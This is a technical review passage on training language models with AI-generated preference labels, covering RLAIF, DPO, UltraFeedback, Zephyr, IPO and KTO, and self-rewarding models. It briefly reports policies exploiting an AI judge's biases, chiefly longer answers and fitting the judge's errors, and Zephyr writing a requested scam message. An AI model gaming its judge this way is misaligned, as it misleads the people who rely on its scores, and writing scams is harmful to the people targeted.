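These results don't establish that AI and human labels are equally good. The human evaluation covered about 2,000 prompts, each rated by three people, but these were spread over all the experiments, so a difference of two or three percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The estimated win rate of 47% for RLAIF against RLHF, on summaries of equal length, is consistent with a small advantage for human labels.

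The tasks were also fairly easy to judge. The summaries averaged about 160 characters, and none of the three tasks centred on long calculations or expert knowledge. The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after correcting for length they found no meaningful improvement from either RLHF or RLAIF. The result therefore applies to tasks where this kind of training worked.

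Model size is another limit. The main comparison used a large judge and a small policy, but a developer training the strongest model in existence has no stronger model to use as a judge. The experiments with PaLM 2 XS as judge are encouraging on this point, though a larger model may not recognise its own mistakes even if a judge can recognise a small model's.

Finally, raters can prefer an answer that contains an error. In one of the paper's examples, a teenager buys a computer for 5,000 kronor and a monitor for about 2,000. The RLAIF summary gives the computer's price as 7,000, while the RLHF summary gives both prices correctly. Elsewhere, the RLHF policy invented details, such as the age of a person who hadn't mentioned it. A check of 70 summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference between the policies, though a sample that small would reveal only large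 differences.

### Labels that were barely better than chance

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Tencent, found a less favourable result with a wider range of tasks. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to label nine answers to each of 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. The model reasoned before scoring each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the scores. People then checked samples of 500 pairs from each main category, leaving out ties.

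The AI labels were right for 78% of pairs on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. They were right for 57% of pairs on reasoning, reading comprehension and summarisation combined. Guessing would be right for 50%. The judge tended to reward detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the labelling for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Their method, hybrid RLAIF, has three stages:

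1. The judge extracts each answer's final result and compares it with a reference solution.
2. Every answer with a correct result beats every answer with a wrong one.
3. The judge compares the reasoning in the correct answers. Pairs of wrong answers count as ties and don't affect the reward model.

Suppose four of nine answers to a question are correct. Of the 36 pairs, 20 contain one correct and one incorrect answer, and the reference solution determines which is better. The judge decides the six pairs in which both answers are correct, and the ten in which both are incorrect are dropped. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple-choice questions. The improvement depends on reference solutions, so some of the human work shifts from comparing answers to supplying correct ones.

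They handled harmful requests separately. They gave the policy 14,000 risky prompts and used GPT-4 to find about 1,000 that drew harmful replies. The policy then rewrote those replies, and each rewrite became the chosen answer in a preference pair, with the original as the rejected answer.

The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method. Human evaluators compared each trained model's answers to 240 test prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning. They also decided whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

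Ordinary RLAIF won 58.1% of the comparisons, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, a loss of 11 answers. Hybrid RLAIF won 56.9%, and its share of satisfactory answers rose to 65.0%, a gain of five answers that could easily be due to chance.

Preference rose while quality fell because training encouraged detail without making the details more reliable. For example, every model correctly calculated the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip as $28.75, and the RLAIF policy won by showing the calculation. But when a prompt asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the RLAIF policy added a long explanation of the poem, and evaluators found the answer unsatisfactory because the explanation was inaccurate.

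Ordinary RLAIF also reduced the average score on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the hybrid method kept it at 47.3. With further training, both averages declined. But better labels did not directly make the model better at mathematics. All three models gave satisfactory answers to just 5 of the 20 mathematics prompts in the human evaluation.

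Li and colleagues didn't train a policy on human labels, so their experiment can't show how much of the damage human labels would have prevented. But it does complicate the common advice, found in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), to use AI feedback for well-defined tasks with objective measures and human feedback for subtler matters of value. GPT-3.5 was least reliable on questions with one right answer, unless it was given that answer.

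### Later comparisons

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o as the judge. It used DPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained models' answers with those of the SFT model.

On summaries, training on GPT-4o's labels gave a win rate of 59.2% against the SFT model, compared with 60.2% for human labels. On dialogue, the win rates were 49.2% and 55.7%, so training on GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement over the SFT model.

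But the researchers had altered the human labels. They had trained a reward model on the original labels, then flipped those it disagreed with, which was 20% of the summary labels and 25% of the dialogue labels. With the original human labels, the win rates were 59.4% for summaries and 51.0% for dialogue, only 0.2 and 1.8 points from the rates with AI labels. Most of the human labels' advantage on dialogue had therefore come from flipping labels. With about 4,000 test prompts, even the remaining 1.8-point gap could be due to chance.

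Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and used it to find pairs that GPT-4o had probably labelled wrongly. Correcting some of these with cleaned human labels, which covered 6–7% of the data, raised the win rates to 62.3% on summaries and 58.1% on dialogue. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs gave 59.8% and 52.5%. Human labels therefore seem to help much more on pairs that are difficult for the judge, although the cleaning probably contributed too.

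The training method can also change the result. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) obtained labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO did worse with the probe's labels than with 50,000 original labels, while IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, did better with the probe's labels. DPO was the method most sensitive to label errors, so a comparison that uses only DPO may understate how well imperfect machine labels work with another method.

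AI judges have since improved, but unevenly. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) had three human annotators and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compare answers to engineering and cooking questions. The model agreed with individual annotators 62–80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. With only 60 items per subject, the study shows at most that the model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another.

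Specialist judgement remains harder for AI judges. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) had experts and models assess suggestions for improving websites, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance like Krippendorff's alpha. Experts reached 0.72 with one another, but GPT-5.4 reached only 0.48 with the human majority, partly because it approved too many suggestions. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. By comparison, the judge in *EUDAIMONIA* reached 0.71 with human annotators when checking answers against explicit rules.

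These agreement studies didn't train policies on the verdicts, and Lee and colleagues' results show that label accuracy only loosely predicts the results of training. Their study used human and AI labels for the same pairs and had people judge the trained policies, so it still gives more direct evidence, but that evidence comes from 2023 models.

Developers have adopted AI labels without removing human judgement entirely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses no new human labels. For one stage of reinforcement learning, it takes prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data, ignores their human labels, and gets its rewards from an open reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. It excludes prompts with complicated instructions from this stage because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer had followed them. The training data for the Skywork series came partly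 from people. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the LLM judges followed guidelines written for human annotators and saw up to eight human-checked examples before labelling each pair.

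## Judge scores become fine-tuning examples and DPO pairs

AI labels make preference data cheaper, but the RLAIF recipe still ends in reinforcement learning. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that it keeps the computational load of RLHF. A PPO run may need four models at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), and it samples new answers throughout. In 2023, two developments opened preference training to groups without the systems to run PPO: a loss function that trains the policy directly on pairs, and a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated about a quarter of a million answers.

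### Deriving the DPO loss

The loss comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They began with the best possible policy under the KL-penalised objective. For a prompt x, it is:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer. Rewriting the objective shows why no other policy does better:

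E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise.

The next step is to turn the formula for π\* around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z(x)

The reward of an answer is β times its log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model. The constant is impractical to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both answers in a pair have the same prompt.

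What remains is a formula for the probability of a choice that contains only the two models. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy they were training in the place of π\* and minimised the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

The DPO loss is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the score, so the policy acts as its own reward model. In principle, this substitution doesn't restrict which reward functions can be learned. Rafailov and colleagues proved that for any reward function, some policy represents it up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

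### One pair, and what the gradient does

For example, the chosen answer in a pair might have a log-ratio of +1, which means the policy gives it about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model does. The rejected answer might have a log-ratio of −3, which means the policy gives it about a twentieth of the reference model's probability. With β at 0.1, the implied rewards are 0.1 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.4. The implied probability of the recorded choice is sigmoid(0.4), or 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69.

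These large changes in probability move the prediction only from 50% to 60% because β is small. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.5 requires a gap of 15 between the log-ratios, which is the shift of three million to one in the earlier example. Spread over an answer of 200 tokens, that is a change of about 8% per token.

A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are multiplied by β and by a weight equal to the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the wrong choice. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, shrinks towards 0 as the policy agrees more with the label, and approaches 1 if the policy strongly disagrees. In the example it is 0.40. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

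The DPO loss gives the most weight to pairs where the policy and the label disagree most, and these will include pairs that the judge got wrong. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss as +1 and −3, even though a log-ratio of −2 means the chosen answer has become less likely than before training. Some of the probability taken from the rejected answer can go to answers that no judge has scored.

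### How DPO compared with PPO

The original DPO experiments used models of up to six billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive of two continuations as chosen. At any distance from the reference model, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO received the classifier's own scores as its reward.

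For Reddit summaries, the researchers used human labels to train GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two policies directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when told to judge conciseness as well as quality, but only 47% when told just to pick the better summary of the post. PPO came out ahead with the simpler prompt because GPT-4 then favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

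The evidence on dialogue is more limited. Rafailov and colleagues could obtain only one PPO model for Anthropic's dialogue data, and it did no better than a base model without fine-tuning, so they compared DPO with picking the best of 128 answers by reward-model score. DPO did about as well or better, with far less computation per answer. They also noticed a slight decline in performance late in training and asked whether it was a form of overoptimisation. Together, the results show that DPO could compete with particular implementations of PPO on small models.

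A separate reward model still has some advantages over DPO. It can score new answers to unlabelled prompts, whereas DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset. Liu and colleagues add that a reward model can make better use of limited data and be more robust if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They consider DPO most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to represent the preferences behind the labels.

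DPO also works best if the reference model could plausibly have written the answers in the pairs. The answers in public datasets, however, rarely come from the model that a developer wants to train. When the pairs come from other models, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model.

### How UltraFeedback was built

In mid-2023, open developers had few preference pairs covering general conversation. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) considered this the main reason open models had hardly benefited from preference training, and used GPT-4 to supply more preference labels.

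The researchers drew 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. The prompts include ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, standard language tasks, questions with false premises, and the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected one answer from each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, two much weaker open models.

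If every answer in a certain style came from a strong model, a reward model could learn to recognise the style instead of the quality. To prevent this, the researchers included several sizes of the same model family, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that similar styles appeared at different levels of quality. They also gave each answering model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty, to make the answers more varied.

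GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for following the instructions, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. The prompt defined each score, showed all four answers together so that GPT-4 would apply one standard to them, and required a reason for each rating. This produced about a million ratings. In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer alone, wrote a critique with suggestions for improvement, and gave an overall score.

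The four answers to each prompt make six possible pairs, so the prompts could yield 383,802 in total. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, and the missing 11% are presumably ties.

To check the labels, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three sets of test prompts. Counting ties, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance, and the students agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority of the three in 68.6% of cases. It was about as reliable as another student, but most people would still dispute many of its labels.

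The researchers also trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on UltraFeedback alone. It predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%, but three of the four tests came from the same sources as those additions. On the remaining test, accuracy barely changed (65.1% and 65.2%). Replacing the aspect ratings in that mixture with GPT-4's overall scores reduced accuracy on the same test to 62.0%. Splitting quality into aspects may have helped, but GPT-4 also saw the four answers side by side when it rated aspects and one at a time when it gave overall scores, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

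Cui and colleagues used their reward model to train their own open model with PPO. As judged by GPT-4, the model's average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. They then checked 266 of the trained model's comparisons against the majority vote of the students. The average win rates were close, at 67.3% for GPT-4 and 64.3% for the students, but GPT-4 and the students disagreed widely, and in opposite directions, on two benchmarks against GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 put the trained model's win rate at 57.1% on one and 61.0% on the other, while the students put it at 68.1% and 46.3%.

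### Turning four scores into training data

UltraFeedback contains ratings, and a developer has to decide how to turn them into examples. Suppose that four answers to a prompt have average ratings of 4.75 (A), 4.5 (B), 3.25 (C) and 2.0 (D). Several rules are possible:

| Rule | What this prompt contributes |
|---|---|
| Keep the best | A, as an example for supervised fine-tuning |
| Pair the best with a random other | A over B, A over C or A over D, each with a chance of one in three |
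| Pair the best with the worst | A over D |
| Use every pair | Six pairs |
| Use every pair with a gap of at least 0.5 | Five pairs, without A over B |

Keeping only the best answer to each prompt is the simplest rule, but it discards three of every four answers the judge scored. The best answer may also be poor. An answer with an average rating of 3 would win if the other three were worse, and supervised fine-tuning would train the policy to reproduce it. Setting a minimum score avoids this, but drops the prompts where no answer reaches it.

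Zheng and colleagues found that judges agree with people more often when the difference in quality is large, so pairing the best answer with the worst gives the most reliable labels. But answers A and D may differ in so many ways that the pair contains little information about what makes a good answer better. If D is in the wrong language or breaks off halfway, the policy can tell the two apart without learning anything about accuracy.

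Pairing A with a random partner gives a mixture of easy and hard pairs. One time in three, the partner will be B, which scores 0.25 lower than A. That gap could come from a one-point difference on one aspect, and a second run of the judge might reverse it. The standard DPO loss doesn't use the size of the gap, so A over B counts as much as A over D.

Dropping pairs with small score gaps removes many nearly random labels. It also removes correct labels on fine distinctions, which may be the most useful ones for training a policy that already avoids gross errors. Developers can keep close pairs but reduce their influence by using soft labels in the loss, as Lee and colleagues did with their reward models. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) instead adapts DPO to pairs without a winner.

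Averaging the aspect ratings can hide a low rating on an important one. An answer rated 5, 5, 5 and 2 averages 4.25 and beats an answer rated 4 on all four aspects. If the 2 is for truthfulness, training on the pair teaches the model to prefer the less truthful answer. Because the aspects are rated separately, a developer who cares most about accuracy could require the chosen answer to score at least as high on truthfulness as the rejected one.

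### Zephyr-7B

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released the first widely noticed model to combine DPO with UltraFeedback. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest open base model of its size, and collected no human labels of their own.

They first fine-tuned the model on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model capitalised words incorrectly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when a user asked how to clean a car. The researchers corrected the capitalisation, filtered out unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 conversations.

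For DPO, they marked the answer with the highest average rating as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They preferred this to always rejecting the worst answer because it gave more variety and a harder task, but they didn't report a comparison of the two rules. They set β to 0.1 and trained on the pairs for three epochs. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

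The table gives the scores that Tunstall and colleagues reported in October 2023. MT-Bench scores are GPT-4's ratings out of 10. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the paper lists MMLU scores only for open models.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
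| Zephyr-7B | 7.34 | 90.6 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 6.84 | – | 55.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.7 | 69.8 |
| WizardLM 70B | 7.71 | – | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 89.4 | – |
| Claude 2 | 8.06 | 91.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.3 | – |

Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, beat Llama 2 Chat 70B on one chat benchmark and came close on the other. Meta had trained the larger model on a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr remained well behind it on MMLU. Preference training had made Zephyr better at chat than its size suggested, but could not give it the knowledge of a model ten times as large. Zephyr was also much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and coding.

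The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI feedback, since the two models had different base models, fine-tuning data and training methods. The paper's ablations, in which the researchers trained Mistral 7B with different combinations of steps, are more informative. Each step here lasted for one pass through the data:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8 |
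| Fine-tuning on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| UltraChat, then fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback pairs | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO alone failed because the model never learned the format of a conversation. After answering, it printed the markers that separate the speakers.

Fine-tuning on the best answers did not help either. Tunstall and colleagues write that it had no impact, but both scores fell, and the seven-point drop on AlpacaEval is too large to be chance. DPO used the same chosen answers and did better, so much of the useful information apparently came from the rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found that fine-tuning on chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the SFT model.

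Despite these results, fine-tuning on answers picked by a judge can still help. It did for Scheurer and colleagues, whose selected summaries were revisions that addressed a specific fault in the model's own drafts. In UltraFeedback, the best of four answers may be no better than what a model trained on UltraChat already writes, and its style varies with the model that wrote it.

The benefit of DPO itself is less clear than the paper suggests when it describes a large increase on both benchmarks. After one pass through the preference pairs, the AlpacaEval score rose by 0.4 points, well within the standard error of about 1.2, and the MT-Bench score rose by 0.36. The final model's higher scores came after two further passes through the same pairs.

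Those extra passes are surprising, because after the first pass the model already ranked every training pair as GPT-4 had, so it must have fitted GPT-4's mistakes as well as its sound judgements. This did not visibly lower its benchmark scores. But longer DPO training made the model worse if the researchers had first fine-tuned it on UltraChat for more than one pass.

GPT-4 also both rated the training data and graded the two chat benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favours models trained on its outputs, and that it favours long answers that may be wrong. One of their hand-picked examples illustrates the second problem. A start-up invests $8,000 in its first year and half the previous year's amount in each later year. The model before DPO gave $16,000 as the total for two years, while Zephyr correctly gave $12,000. Asked about the third year, Zephyr correctly answered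 $2,000, but it added an unrequested three-year total of $12,000, which should have been $14,000.

Zephyr scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA, compared with 44.9 for Llama 2 Chat 70B. But UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA questions, so Zephyr may have trained on part of the test, and its higher score is poor evidence that it was more truthful.

The researchers did not train Zephyr for safety. When they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one that requested bank details and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. Training on UltraFeedback was unlikely to prevent this, because Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included conversations about safety in the dataset.

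Later open model families, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, kept DPO on AI-generated preference data as one stage of a longer training process.

### Changing the loss for noisy labels

DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so with enough training a single wrong verdict can push two answers very far apart. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target instead. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes its loss as:

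loss = (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2τ))²

The number τ plays the role of β. If τ is 0.1, the target gap is 5. The worked pair above has a gap of 4, so its loss is 1 and training would widen the gap slightly. At a gap of 10, the loss would be 25 and training would narrow the gap, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

DPO and IPO differ in what they maximise. Liu and colleagues describe a general objective that replaces the reward with a function of the probability that one answer beats another. Choosing the log-odds of that probability gives DPO. The log-odds are 4.6 for a probability of 99%, 9.2 for 99.99%, and infinite for 100%, where no KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. Datasets labelled by a judge usually contain one verdict per pair, so every recorded preference looks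 like 100%. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted to its data and IPO did not.

A fixed target also limits what the policy learns from correct labels. Suppose the rejected answer is e^8, or about 3,000, times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model. With a target gap of 5, the policy fits this pair perfectly when the rejected answer is still about 20 times as probable, so it would still usually write the worse answer. A smaller τ would fix this pair but would also give wrong labels more influence.

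SimPO, a method from 2024, drops the reference model used in DPO. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the policy so that the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a set margin. DPO sums log-ratios over all tokens, so a long answer can build a larger total from small gains, and averaging removes that advantage. This helps when the judge favours length, but the policy can still learn to write long answers if the judge marks the longer answer as chosen in most pairs. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but it leaves nothing in the loss to tie the policy to its starting point.

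Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also from 2024, needs no pairs, only answers labelled good or bad. The loss compares each answer's score, which is β times its log-ratio, with a baseline that reflects how far the policy has moved overall. An example's weight is largest near the baseline and shrinks as the score moves away from it in either direction. If an answer labelled good scores 4 below the baseline, its weight is about 7% of the maximum. A DPO pair that the policy ranks wrongly by the same margin gets 98% of the maximum weight. KTO largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the policy, which limits the damage from a judge's errors but can also discard correct labels on answers that the policy is unlikely to produce.

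KTO would let a developer use all four of UltraFeedback's answers to a prompt without deciding how to pair them. The developer would instead choose a cut-off between good and bad answers, say an average rating of 4. A lenient judge would put nearly every answer above that cut-off, because it relies on the judge's absolute scores. Pairs avoid this problem because they depend only on how the judge ranks answers to the same prompt.

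## Newly sampled answers and models that judge themselves

Hugging Face trained Zephyr on off-policy data, using answers that other models had written, and went through the same pairs three times. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two mismatches between such data and the policy. The answers may be unlike the policy's from the start, and they become less like them as training changes what the policy writes. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, reduces the initial mismatch but not the later one.

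The DPO loss can therefore fall without any visible improvement. Suppose a rejected answer is in a style that the policy hardly ever uses. Making that answer a thousand times less likely adds 6.9 to the gap between the log-ratios. With β at 0.1, this raises the implied probability of the recorded choice from 50% to 67%, but a user would notice no difference. The policy may also pick up a new habit, such as ending every answer with an offer of further help. If no answer in the dataset shows this habit, the labels give no training signal against it.

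RLHF avoids part of this problem because it scores newly sampled answers, though its reward model still comes from a fixed dataset.

### Labelling what the policy writes now

Guo and colleagues' remedy, online AI feedback, has the judge label new pairs throughout training:

1. The current policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. An LLM judge compares them in both orders, and the average decides which answer is chosen.
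3. A DPO step updates the policy on that pair.
4. The updated policy answers the next prompt.

The policy's parameters now affect both which answers enter the loss and the loss itself. The researchers ignore the effect on which answers enter and treat each labelled pair as fixed data, so the update is an ordinary DPO update.

They reused the tasks and models of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, with PaLM 2 XS as the policy and the large PaLM 2 as the judge. The offline policies trained on the human-labelled pairs in the original datasets. On summaries, Gemini Pro preferred offline DPO to the SFT model much less often after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after 4,000. The researchers then picked the best version of each policy and showed its answers to human raters. They also tested IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops widening the gap between two answers once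 it is large enough.

| Loss and task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO, helpful replies | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmless replies | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

When raters compared summaries from four policies at once, they preferred the summary from online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, and called the rest ties.

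These gains are large, but the online policies both trained on their own answers and used AI labels instead of the human labels used offline. Lee and colleagues had found the two kinds of label about equally good on these tasks, so the newly sampled answers probably account for most of the gain. An offline run on AI-labelled pairs would have separated the two effects.

Online feedback also lets a developer change the goal by editing the judge's prompt, without training a new reward model. When Guo and colleagues prompted the judge to prefer shorter answers, the policy's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the policy still did better than the SFT model. The policy would presumably learn a judge's unintended preferences just as readily.

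Later work changed other parts of the method. *BPO* (2024) ties the policy to the model that sampled the current answers, whereas Guo and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference throughout. *BPO* reports better results than ordinary online DPO on the same kinds of task. *Direct Advantage Regression* replaces the judge's choices with scores and uses them to weight answers in supervised fine-tuning. It also reports better results than online AI feedback.

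Calling a judge at every update is expensive, so iterative DPO reduces the cost by working in rounds. In each round, the policy answers thousands of prompts, a judge or reward model labels the answers, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The data are new at the start of each round and become slightly outdated as the policy changes.

### A policy that grades its own answers

The policy itself can be the judge in such a loop. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They hoped that a judge that improved along with the policy would remove the limit that a fixed reward model sets.

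They started with 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no scores or reasons. The researchers had a fine-tuned version of the model write both, and kept its evaluations only if the scores matched the human ranking. Supervised fine-tuning on all these examples produced the first model. Each later round had five steps:

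1. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which the researchers did not train further, wrote new prompts modelled on the seed examples.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The grading prompt gave up to five points, adding one for each criterion the answer met, from relevance to expert knowledge.
4. The answer with the highest score became the chosen one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. If the scores were equal, the researchers dropped the pair.
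5. DPO on these pairs produced the next model.

The second model was trained on 3,964 pairs built from the first model's verdicts, and the third on 6,942 pairs built from the second's. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Judging accuracy is how often the model ranked two Open Assistant answers in the same order as people had.

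| Model | Wins and losses against the previous model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Judging accuracy | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.5% and 30.9% (against the SFT model) | 9.9 | 6.78 | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second | 55.5% and 11.7% | 15.4 | 7.01 | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 47.7% and 12.5% | 20.4 | 7.25 | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The third model scored higher on AlpacaEval than Claude 2 (17.2) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8). But its answers had more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledged might explain some of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found a growing advantage over the SFT model. This comparison is better evidence that the models improved than of how much they improved.

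The improvement was narrow. AlpacaEval win rates did not rise in mathematics or logical reasoning. The third model scored lower than the first on four of the five standard tests in the paper's main table, including science questions (53.1, down from 57.5) and school mathematics (57.7, down from 60.3).

Most of the improvement in the model's judging came from examples filtered by human rankings, which raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added only three points. The wording of the grading prompt had a much larger effect than self-training. With a prompt that had the model choose from five quality levels instead of adding up points, accuracy was 26.6%. This is far below chance for a forced choice, so the model had probably given many answers the same score.

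The researchers also used other models, taking prompts from Llama 2 Chat and using Claude 2 to decide when to stop each DPO run. As with Zephyr, fine-tuning on good answers alone didn't help, but training on preference pairs did.

### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model to write better answers, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. If judging doesn't keep up, the model soon stops improving or starts to exploit the judge's errors. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and two universities, therefore adds a third role, in which the model judges its own judgements.

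The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the judging examples from the earlier study. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most, because the model's grading was least certain there. The model then compared pairs of its own gradings of that answer and chose the one that followed the grading instructions more accurately. The best and worst gradings became a preference pair, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers.

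The researchers also changed how they selected the chosen and rejected answers, to stop the model's answers growing longer. For example, if the scores for a prompt range from 3.8 to 4.8, then with the final round's setting the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2.

The table compares this method with self-rewarding under the same length control. The scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for length. The model scored 25.5 before the first round.

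| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Self-rewarding alone produced about 70% of the total gain, this time without longer answers. Training the judge added four points by the last round. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, the final scores were 27.3 without judge training and 29.1 with it, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

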